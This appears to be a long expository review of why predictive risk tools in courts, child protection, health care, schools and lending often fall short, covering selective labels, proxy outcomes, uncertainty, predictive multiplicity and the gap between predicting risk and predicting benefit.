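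Rambachan replaces these assumptions with a weaker one. It allows some recorded facts, such as race and age, to affect how much a judge wants to release someone, but requires that others, such as earlier missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom miss court, and detains another group of the same race and age, of whom at most 30% would have missed court, according to the bounds from lenient judges. No cut-off can explain these decisions, because if the judge detained everyone above some level of risk, every released group would average below that level and every detained group above it.

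*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, each with at least 5,000 cases. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, treating predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants too much alike. The figure is a minimum because the test misses any mistake that hidden information could explain. But it could still be too high, because judges may, for example, go easier on married defendants, and the data don't record marriage.

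Rambachan's results support replacing judges less strongly than those of Kleinberg and colleagues. Rambachan simulated giving a model the decisions of the judges who made mistakes, and scored the results by a weighted sum of missed court dates and detentions under worst-case assumptions. Giving the model only the decisions on the highest- and lowest-risk defendants, where the mistakes occurred, was never worse than leaving the judges alone and was up to 20% better. Giving it every decision was up to 25% worse under some weightings. Part of the contrast comes from the worst-case scoring, which assumes the outcome least favorable to the model whenever it is uncertain what a detained person would have done if released.

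Newer methods still need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges when the decision maker sees unrecorded information. Its exact estimates depend on two assumptions: that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are missing, and that every kind of person has some chance of having an outcome recorded. In the worked example, the warning sign breaks the first assumption. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studies that validate court tools often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about.

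### When the record holds a different outcome

Even complete records may cover the wrong outcome. Courts want to predict crime, but nobody records all crimes, so developers use arrests as a substitute, called a proxy outcome. Coston and colleagues point out that police arrest some racial groups more often even for offences that are about equally common across groups. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore still be quite inaccurate about crime.

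Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a well-known example from health care, the use of medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients in the United States tend to get worse care, so their costs understate how ill they are. If two patients are equally sick, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $7,000 because she gets fewer appointments, a perfect forecast of costs would put the second patient lower on the list for extra help. A more accurate model would, if anything, make this worse, because it would reproduce the difference in care more exactly.

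The Colorado model predicts foster placement as a proxy for maltreatment. Coston and colleagues cite some evidence for this proxy from a study of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which children with a high predicted risk of removal were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. This evidence is useful because child-protection staff do not decide who goes to hospital. But the authorities do decide placement, normally after an investigation. A child whose report nobody investigates is usually recorded as "not removed" whether or not the child is safe.

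Developers could instead predict whether a child will be reported to the hotline again, which agencies can observe for every child. But this introduces a different error, because people more readily report poor families and families of colour at the same level of danger. Neither outcome covers everything a hotline team worries about, which includes both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Methods exist to correct for proxies, but Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that they become unreliable when the decision itself changes the outcome, as an investigation may do by bringing a family help.

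### Outcomes still to come and patterns that expire

Some labels are wrong because the outcome has not happened yet. For the IBM resignation model, Varshney and Alemzadeh applied the label "leaver" to past employees who had resigned and "stayer" to everyone still at the company. But the model was meant to predict resignations over the next six months, and some of the "stayers" were about to resign. If 3% of 10,000 current employees leave in those six months, the training data contain 300 wrong labels. These errors are especially harmful because the mislabeled employees are probably the ones who most resemble past leavers, and the model learns from them that such people stay.

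Developers can avoid this by going back six months and labelling everyone by what they did next, but then the newest usable data are six months old. For a two-year outcome like the Colorado model's, the data are two years old before anyone starts building, so conditions have had more time to change.

The retention contracts in the IBM data created a pattern that was bound to end. Changes in the law can also make past patterns out of date. New York overhauled its bail system in 2019 and restricted when judges could set bail, so Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their results from 2008 to 2013 still apply. A tool can also make its own data obsolete by influencing decisions.

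### Moving a model to a new place

Many agencies and hospitals lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy one developed elsewhere. It may not perform as well in the new setting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of nine sentencing tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.42, worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples explain only part of the spread.

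A buyer can predict part of the change in a model's error rate before using the tool, from the ages of its own patients. Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. It will err in 8% of cases at a hospital where 20% of patients are older, and in 14% at one where 60% are older. This calculation assumes that older patients at the two hospitals are alike in everything else that matters, and the buyer can check this only with local outcomes.

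The standard cautionary example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, included the model in its software, and many hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, as Liu and colleagues recount. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases, less than twice the roughly 18% that alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught. Staff also learn to ignore frequent alerts.

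These figures describe one product as it was in 2021, and other sepsis tools have done better since. Liu and colleagues cite one that still worked when researchers tested it at another location in 2025. A 2024 comparison found that mortality was lower after a different tool was introduced than before, although other changes in care in that period could have contributed. A hospital therefore can't infer much about one sepsis tool from the record of another.

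### Questions to ask before building

Coston and colleagues call a model valid if it predicts what its users think it predicts. They argue that validity comes before fairness, because it is hard to tell whether a tool treats people fairly without knowing what it measures. They outline questions for developers, managers, frontline staff and community members to discuss before anyone builds anything. Participants start by describing the decision and what it is meant to achieve, then say what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. The answers below follow their illustrations for a child-protection hotline.

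| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What would you ask the oracle? | Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year? |
| Which recorded outcomes come closest? | A new report within six months, or removal within two years |
| For whom is the outcome on record? | New reports for every child, removal mainly after an investigation |
| Can the decision change the outcome? | Yes, if an investigation leads to services that help the parents |
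| Why should each input matter? | Past neglect may recur, and a grandmother's regular care may protect a child |
| How will future cases differ from past ones? | Teachers now have to report suspicions, so there are more calls |
| What would the tool add? | A summary of records that staff have no time to read |

Checklists for responsible AI usually ask whether a team has taken every step before release. Coston and colleagues object that this treats release as the default, and their own questions allow a team to decide not to build. They had not yet tried the questions with agencies, so it is unknown whether asking them would stop a bad project.

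No project will get perfect answers, if only because the data always come from the past. The size of each gap matters, and an agency can sometimes work it out in advance. With selective labels, it can count how often people with a given kind of record were released. If 95% were released, the missing outcomes leave a range of only five percentage points for the true rate. If 60% were released, as in the worked example, the range is forty points wide, and a score of 15% is a poor guide to what would happen if the court released everyone.

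## How uncertain a prediction about one person is

A score can be uncertain even if the records are complete and contain the right outcome. A single number such as 30% doesn't show how much the outcome depends on chance, how much data there is on similar people, or whether an equally good model would have given a different number. The cases in this table are invented.

| Source of uncertainty | What may lie behind a score of 30% | What could reduce it |
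|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | 300 of 1,000 people with the same record had the outcome | New kinds of facts about the person, if there are any |
| Little data on similar people | 3 of 10 did | Records of more such people |
| Arbitrary modelling choices | An equally accurate model gives 55% | Comparing or averaging several models |

A rate estimated from few people is much less certain than one estimated from many. Suppose every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand. If 300 of 1,000 people then had the outcome, the true rate would be between about 27% and 33%, with 95% probability. If 3 of 10 people had it, the range would be about 11% to 61%.

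Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even with plentiful data and a good model. Epistemic uncertainty can come from sparse data or from modelling choices. These two sources overlap because sparse data usually allow more models to fit equally well, but a developer's choices can change someone's score even when data are plentiful.

### One person in many groups

Suppose a court's tool gives 1,000 defendants a 30% chance of missing their court date, and 300 of them miss it, so the score is calibrated. These defendants also differ in two facts that the tool doesn't use.

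| | No earlier missed date | Earlier missed date |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 50 of 400 miss court (12.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Has no job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Suppose a man has a job and has missed a court date before. The rate is 30% among everyone with his score, 20% among those with a job, 44% among those with an earlier missed date, and 35% among those with both. A tool could use any of these rates and be calibrated. A court that knows both facts should prefer 35%, but a third fact would divide his group again.

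The problem of choosing which group to use when estimating one person's risk is known as the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of Sam, who may die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. Adding more facts makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left. The death rate may not settle at a stable value as the group shrinks, and nobody can check whether it does, because the group eventually has too few people to estimate a rate.

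The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, objected in 1942 to giving a person the group's rate. Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life makes him certain either to reoffend or not to. In a good answer to such arguments, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill said that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their earlier patients either.

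Dawid proposes judging forecasts by outcomes, without assuming that a true individual risk exists. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days but not over the odd-numbered days alone. A stricter test checks calibration within every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must be nearly the same in the long run. However, either of them could change the forecasts for a few individuals and still pass. Outcomes can therefore show that a forecasting method is wrong without establishing the right number for one defendant.

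Dawid concludes that a risk always depends on the information it is based on. He thinks courts might reasonably restrict a tool to a few facts, perhaps fixed by law, because its forecasts are then easier to validate. But the tool will then ignore something relevant about some defendants, who would have to raise it on appeal.

### How well anyone can predict a life outcome

In the court example, forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the two extra facts to forecast each group's own rate lowers it only to about 0.185. Researchers express this reduction as $R^2$, the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with forecasting the average for everyone. Here it is 1 − 0.185/0.21, or about 0.12. The AUC of the same forecasts is 0.70, which is typical of the pretrial instruments used in American courts. So a tool can rank people moderately well and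 still leave most of the uncertainty about each of them.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known attempt to find out how much of this uncertainty anyone can remove. The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants in the challenge received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between birth and age nine through interviews, tests and home visits. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

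The organisers scored 160 teams on the same held-out data, so one team's choice of method is unlikely to explain the low scores. The best $R^2$ was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with only four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for the families who experienced the event and small for everyone else.

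Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the best model had predicted. They also split the expected squared error of any model $h$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big].$$

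The variance term measures how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, although recording new kinds of facts about people can reduce it. The remaining term, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with that record. Training the model on more cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error.

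The interviews gave examples of what records miss. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last data collection before the outcome was measured, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term in the basement playing video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, although the prediction was 3.15, and it recovered once his mother made him work upstairs again. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

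Interviews can't prove that these events caused the grades, but they suggest why better questionnaires might not help much. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many more questions can lower irreducible error but raise learning error, because even 12,942 yes-or-no facts allow far more possible records than there have ever been people.

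Two studies from 2026 test whether the Challenge's poor predictions were due to the particular outcomes or data it used. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the survey the Challenge used, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But for height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the full procedure.

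*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge with far more data, in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model trained on government records, which covered about four million people, identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Its accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases. The best model based on a much smaller survey identified 66%, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Much of that advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. The same advantage would be harder to get in a bail hearing, where defendants have an obvious reason to say they will return to court.

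Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determine who tries for a child, and only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure are random. A model given all three facts about the people in the survey would still miss between 1% and 17% of those who had a child, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The best real model missed 34%. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for at most about half of that model's misses. Some of the other misses are probably due to chance too, since the simulation left out luck in work, health and relationships.

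Large differences between groups don't make individuals predictable either. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) studied 121,000 American men born in 1910. On average, college graduates lived almost three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, but a model using education, income, race, occupation and other facts from the 1940 census explained just 1.3% of the variation in age at death. It explained even less among Black men and men with little education or income.

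Some predictions about people are more accurate than these. Breen and Seltzer mention a study that reached an $R^2$ of 0.5 for socioeconomic status in midlife, and predictions over a few days are usually easier than predictions over six years. In the Dutch challenge, which ended in 2024, a fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees, and current or future models might do better. But no model could have taken account of Bella's father's death, because the data were collected before he died.

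### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions. Suppose three models predict whether ten borrowers will repay, and each is right about eight of them. Model 1 is wrong about Ana and Ben, Model 2 about Ben and Carl, and Model 3 about Dev and Eve. The lender uses Model 1.

Two measures are common. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models. Here it is 50%, because the predictions for Ana, Ben, Carl, Dev and Eve would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the lender switched to a single competing model. Switching to Model 2 changes the predictions for Ana and Carl, and switching to Model 3 changes those for Ana, Ben, Dev and Eve, so the discrepancy is 40%. When models produce scores rather than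 yes-or-no predictions, researchers can report the spread of each person's scores across the models.

All of these measures depend on which models are included in the comparison, and models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the predictions of the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission's predictions were to the actual outcomes. In the Dutch registers, all of the top five models missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

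### An experiment in college admissions

If a score depends partly on arbitrary choices, the decisions people make with it may depend on those choices too. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective American university with 19,545 real applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional and wanted a score to help admissions officers decide where to direct their attention. Officers saw a number from 1 to 10, the applicant's decile by predicted chance of admission. The university did not use the score to admit or reject anyone automatically.

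The researchers built two models with the same inputs and method, but trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of held-out applications and 0.81 and 0.82 on another. Yet they put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. For about 41% of all applicants, the two scores were at least two deciles apart.

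For each applicant, a random draw decided which model's score the officers saw, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it. This design avoids deliberately giving anyone a bad score, since neither model was clearly better. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference is 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. There was also no clear effect among the 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and so had a better chance of getting in.

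Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But very few applicants get in, and an applicant would care about a one-point effect that raised a 4% chance of admission to 5%, an increase of a quarter. The experiment therefore leaves room for some arbitrariness.

It is also unclear why the officers' decisions changed so little. They may have used the scores but discounted modest differences, or they may have largely ignored them. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores mattered. But the same pattern would appear if no officer had looked at a score, because the models had learned to predict what officers usually decide. Officers who ignore scores avoid being misled by arbitrary ones but also lose the benefit of accurate ones.

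The experiment is good evidence that experienced staff can keep arbitrary differences between models from greatly affecting outcomes, at least when they have essays and recommendation letters to read and the score is only a rough guide. It doesn't show that staff correct a model's mistakes. Admissions has no agreed right answer to check against, and if both models underrated the same applicant, the random draw between them made no difference to that applicant. The result may not carry over to a tool that issues a recommendation, or to staff who have only a few minutes and little other information.

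### Estimating what a model doesn't know

Most models give a probability without a measure of how well the data support it. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to estimate this. Bayesian methods start with a range of possible models, give more weight to those that fit the data, and average their predictions using these weights. An ensemble is a simpler version. Developers train several models in different ways, for instance on different samples of the records. With either method, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is how much the models' predictions differ.

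Suppose five models give one defendant probabilities of 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and give another 5%, 10%, 25%, 45% and 65%. Both averages are 30%. For $K$ models with predictions $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the total variance splits into

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(1-p_k)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2,$$

where the last term measures disagreement. The total is 0.21 for both defendants. Disagreement makes up 0.0002 of it for the one and 0.05, nearly a quarter, for the other. A tool could display this difference or hand the second case to a person without a score.

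Disagreement between models tends to be larger where data are sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer model trained mostly on older patients, which may make more errors on younger ones. But disagreement can also be small where there are no data at all. For example, the resignation risk of the IBM employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion could be predicted with a logistic regression in which the log-odds of resigning rise in a straight line with years since promotion. Suppose three versions of this model fit the data about equally well. All predict a 25% chance of resigning at three years, but their log-odds rise by 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 per year. At five years, where there are many employees to learn from, they predict 38%, 43% and 48%. At 17 years, they predict 96%, 99% and nearly 100%.

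The three models therefore agree more closely, and make far more confident predictions, about the person about whom the data provide the least information. Both the agreement and the confidence come entirely from their shared assumption of a straight line. Someone who has stayed for 17 years without a promotion may in fact be unusually content. A decision tree would make a different mistake, such as grouping this employee with everyone who had waited more than six years and giving them all the same probability.

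A more direct check is to measure how much a person's record differs from the training records, for example from the hundred most similar ones. This can flag the IBM employee whatever the models predict. But someone has to decide which differences count, which is the reference class problem again. With thousands of variables, almost everyone is unusual in some way, so a check that weights all variables equally may flag people for irrelevant differences and miss the one that matters.

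None of these methods detects an error in the records. In the earlier example of a judge who detained people with an unrecorded warning sign, every model trained on the court's records would predict the same rate, 15%, and no defendant would look unusual. With enough records, the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero, although the true rate was 25%.

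## From a prediction to an action

A lender may know that an applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting and still not know whether to approve the loan. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In many other decisions, it also depends on how much the action would change the outcome.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose an action is worth taking only if a bad outcome would otherwise follow, as with advanced surgery for a tumour that may be malignant. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad outcome, $c_{FP}$ the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act when it was necessary (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, so acting is better when

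$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless operation, the risk threshold for operating is 1/(1+9), or 10%, which clinicians often recommend for ovarian tumours. If both errors are equally bad, it is 50%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. If a score shows only half the true risk, a threshold of 10% on the score is equivalent to a threshold of 20% on the true risk.

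The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses the formula includes. In the loans for solar panels in rural India, the applicant, the lender and society each wanted something different. In an invented example, the lender earns $20 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $80 on a default. The lender should approve anyone whose risk of default is below 20/(20+80), or 20%. The applicant wants approval at any risk, which amounts to a threshold of 100%. A public body might also count the $60 that the panels are worth to a family that repays and the $20 that a family loses by defaulting. The total gain is then $80 and the total loss $100, so the threshold is 80/180, or 44%. Given the same prediction of a 30% risk, the lender would reject an applicant whom the public body would approve.

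Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that only the lender's view matches the usual loss function, which penalises wrong predictions. An applicant who is going to default gets the loan only if the model is wrong. Society's concern about discrimination doesn't fit the usual function either, because it depends on who the person is. To reflect that concern, the loss has to include the person's recorded facts $x$, as $L(x,h(x),y)$ instead of $L(h(x),y)$. Adding surnames could therefore make the model more accurate but less fair. Raising or lowering the threshold for everyone would not fix this, because it doesn't change how the model ranks applicants.

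### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Refusing a loan removes the whole risk of default, but a social worker's visit may only reduce the risk to a child, or not change it at all. Write $Y(1)$ for a person's outcome if the agency acts and $Y(0)$ for the outcome if it doesn't, where 1 is the bad outcome. The treatment effect for people with recorded facts $x$ is the average reduction in bad outcomes,

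$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X=x\,].$$

Ranking by risk orders people by $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X=x]$, their risk if nobody acts. Ranking by benefit orders them by $\tau(x)$. The two orders can be opposite. Suppose an agency can make 100 visits and has two groups to choose from.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Risk without a visit | 60% | 30% |
| Risk with a visit | 55% | 15% |
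| Bad outcomes that 100 visits prevent | 5 | 15 |

Without visits, 90 people have the bad outcome. An agency that ranks by risk visits group A, whose risk is 60%, and lowers the total to 85. Visiting group B, whose risk is 30%, would lower it to 75. A better risk model wouldn't help, because both risk estimates are already correct.

People at high risk may gain little from the help they are offered. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a student who is likely to leave school because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring would help that student less than one who is failing. A programme for unemployed Americans had a similar problem. It scored people from 1 to 20 by how long a model predicted they would stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues recount a 2003 study in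 which the model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Ranking people by benefit can also raise problems. Liu and colleagues also estimated how much supervised release in Cook County reduced missed court dates. The reduction was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, but it also differed substantially by race and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. Ranking by benefit would therefore tend to move white non-Hispanic defendants up the list for supervised release. It is unclear whether that would favour them, because supervised release in Cook County means electronic monitoring.

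### Why benefit is harder to predict

Each person either gets a visit or doesn't, so no record contains both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. To estimate the effect, researchers have to compare people who were visited with similar people who weren't. If caseworkers visit the families that worry them most and don't record why they're worried, visited families may do worse than others even though the visits help.

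A randomized trial avoids this problem but needs many people. Suppose a trial takes 200 people from each of the groups above and visits a random half of each. The difference in risk between the unvisited halves is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the trial will almost certainly show which group is riskier. The difference between the two treatment effects is only 10 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the trial has roughly a one in seven chance of wrongly showing that group A gains more. Cutting the standard error from 9 points to 3 would take nine times as many people.

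Even the risk without action can be hard to learn, because staff often acted in past cases. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had tended to put these patients in intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a hospital gave them ordinary care because of their low scores, it would take away the care that had lowered their risk. Decisions can also raise the risk, and sometimes cause the outcome that a tool predicted.

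Ranking by risk is good enough when the action reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If a visit halved each person's risk, it would prevent 30 bad outcomes in group A and 15 in group B, and both rankings would put A first. Liu and colleagues suggest that cash grants to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles might be such a case, if the grants work so well that differences between people hardly matter. An agency may also believe that people in the greatest danger should be helped first, even if others would gain more. In the worked example, that priority results in ten more bad outcomes. Some caseworkers appear to weigh both risk and benefit.

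In 2015, Kleinberg and other researchers argued that many policy decisions, like the decision to carry an umbrella, need only a prediction. An umbrella's effect is already known, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which is of little use to a patient who dies within a year. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived longer than that. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would wait for each futile operation averted, and that predicting death doesn't show who would gain most from a new joint. The second objection is stronger, because the first counts the people who would wait but leaves out the patients who would get their operations.

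### Accurate warnings with uncertain effects

By 2015, about half of American public schools had an early-warning system, which predicts which pupils will drop out so that staff can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied Wisconsin's system using records of about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

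Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing pupils just on either side of its cut-off, who should be nearly alike except for the label and any extra help it brings. The label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have helped a good deal or not at all. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on pupils far below the cut-off, who may need the most help. An earlier randomized trial in 73 schools, which they cite, found that an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on the other outcomes measured.

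The scores were also badly calibrated, and the error differed by race. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted rate was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for others. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would reach White pupils before others who were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as riskiest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% when the model also used facts about each pupil. If extra help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. They conclude that Wisconsin's main problem is a shortage of help that works, since finding the pupils who need it is fairly easy. Their conclusion assumes that help works equally well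 for both groups. They saw no sign of large differences in its effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out. School-level targeting would also miss struggling pupils at good schools.

An advising programme from Georgia State University had a more encouraging result, at least at that university. Each student had a dedicated adviser who helped them plan their degree and received an alert if they went off track. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes a test of the programme with 10,946 students at 11 universities. After six years, it had raised the graduation rate at Georgia State by 7 percentage points, and by 15 points among Black students, according to a presentation published by APLU (2023), an association of public universities. Across all 11 universities, however, Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS*, a summary by the trial's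 evaluators, reports no significant effect on graduation or persistence.

Georgia State's gain could be luck. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of 11 universities showed a significant gain at the usual 5% level. But Georgia State designed the programme and may have run it better. The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* reports that the three universities with significant results by autumn 2019 all kept to about 150 students per adviser and contacted students regularly. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

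### Better predictions or more help

An agency with some extra money can improve its model or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people the agency can help, and $\gamma$ the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, so that the model explains a share $\gamma^2$ of the variation in benefit. If benefits follow a bell curve and help is scarce, then

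$$\frac{\text{gain from a small increase in }\alpha}{\text{gain from an equal increase in }\gamma}\approx\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the agency can help 5% of people and its model explains 4% of the variation, so the correlation $\gamma$ is 0.2. The ratio is 0.2/0.05, or 4. Helping one more person in every hundred then does about four times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01, so improving the model is the better use of money only if it costs less than a quarter as much as helping the extra people.

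This result applies only when most people would benefit from the help. Perdomo excludes actions that can harm people, such as invasive medical tests, where predictions are also valuable for identifying who should not receive them. Detention has the same problem, because jailing more people is not in itself an improvement.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population, can screen 20% of the population, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in need. Under the paper's formula, the agency would find about 44% of the worst-off. A model that explained 45% of the variation would raise this to 54%, while screening twice as many people instead would raise it to 69%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German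 jobseekers showed a similar pattern.

Better prediction and extra capacity would both be expensive, so the choice between them still depends on cost. The calculation also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which isn't true of a child-protection investigation. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that better prediction is worth most when a model explains almost none of the variation in an outcome, or nearly all of it. The best model in the Fragile Families Challenge explained only about 5% of the variation in eviction, so for outcomes like this, better prediction might be worth more than extra capacity, if anyone could achieve it.

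Waiting for more data can also do harm. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that an agency's ranking can get worse over time even as its prediction for each person improves, because the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to identify, tend to drop out first. If 100 pupils each have a 30% chance of leaving school in any year, about 51 will leave before a prediction made after two years can help them.

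### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue against predictive optimization, by which they mean using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions.

1. Developers promise that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public accepts them on that basis. A tool that doesn't keep these promises is not legitimate.
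2. Seven problems undermine the promises. A good prediction may not lead to a good action. The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. The training data differ from the cases the tool meets. Lives are hard to predict. Error rates differ between groups. A proper appeals process uses up the savings. People change their behaviour to get a better score.
3. These problems come from the steps needed to build any such tool, so developers can't fix them without losing what made the approach attractive.
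4. Such tools are therefore illegitimate by default, and developers should have to show why a particular one is an exception.

Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used or consequential tools, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score. They found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in every tool.

The first premise is modest and hard to object to. The second is weaker than the 56 findings make it appear, because some of them rest on evidence about similar tools or on the researchers' own analysis. A real problem may also be too small to make a tool fail. The Colorado score predicts a proxy outcome and relies on old records, yet children fared better when workers could see it. The third premise is partly a matter of definition. Wang and colleagues recommend causal methods and simpler models, but say that each such change moves a tool away from predictive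 optimization. They also accept that their argument applies less strongly to decision support, where a person treats the score as one factor among several. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call the approach presumptively illegitimate and write instead that its problems cause it "to fail on its own terms".

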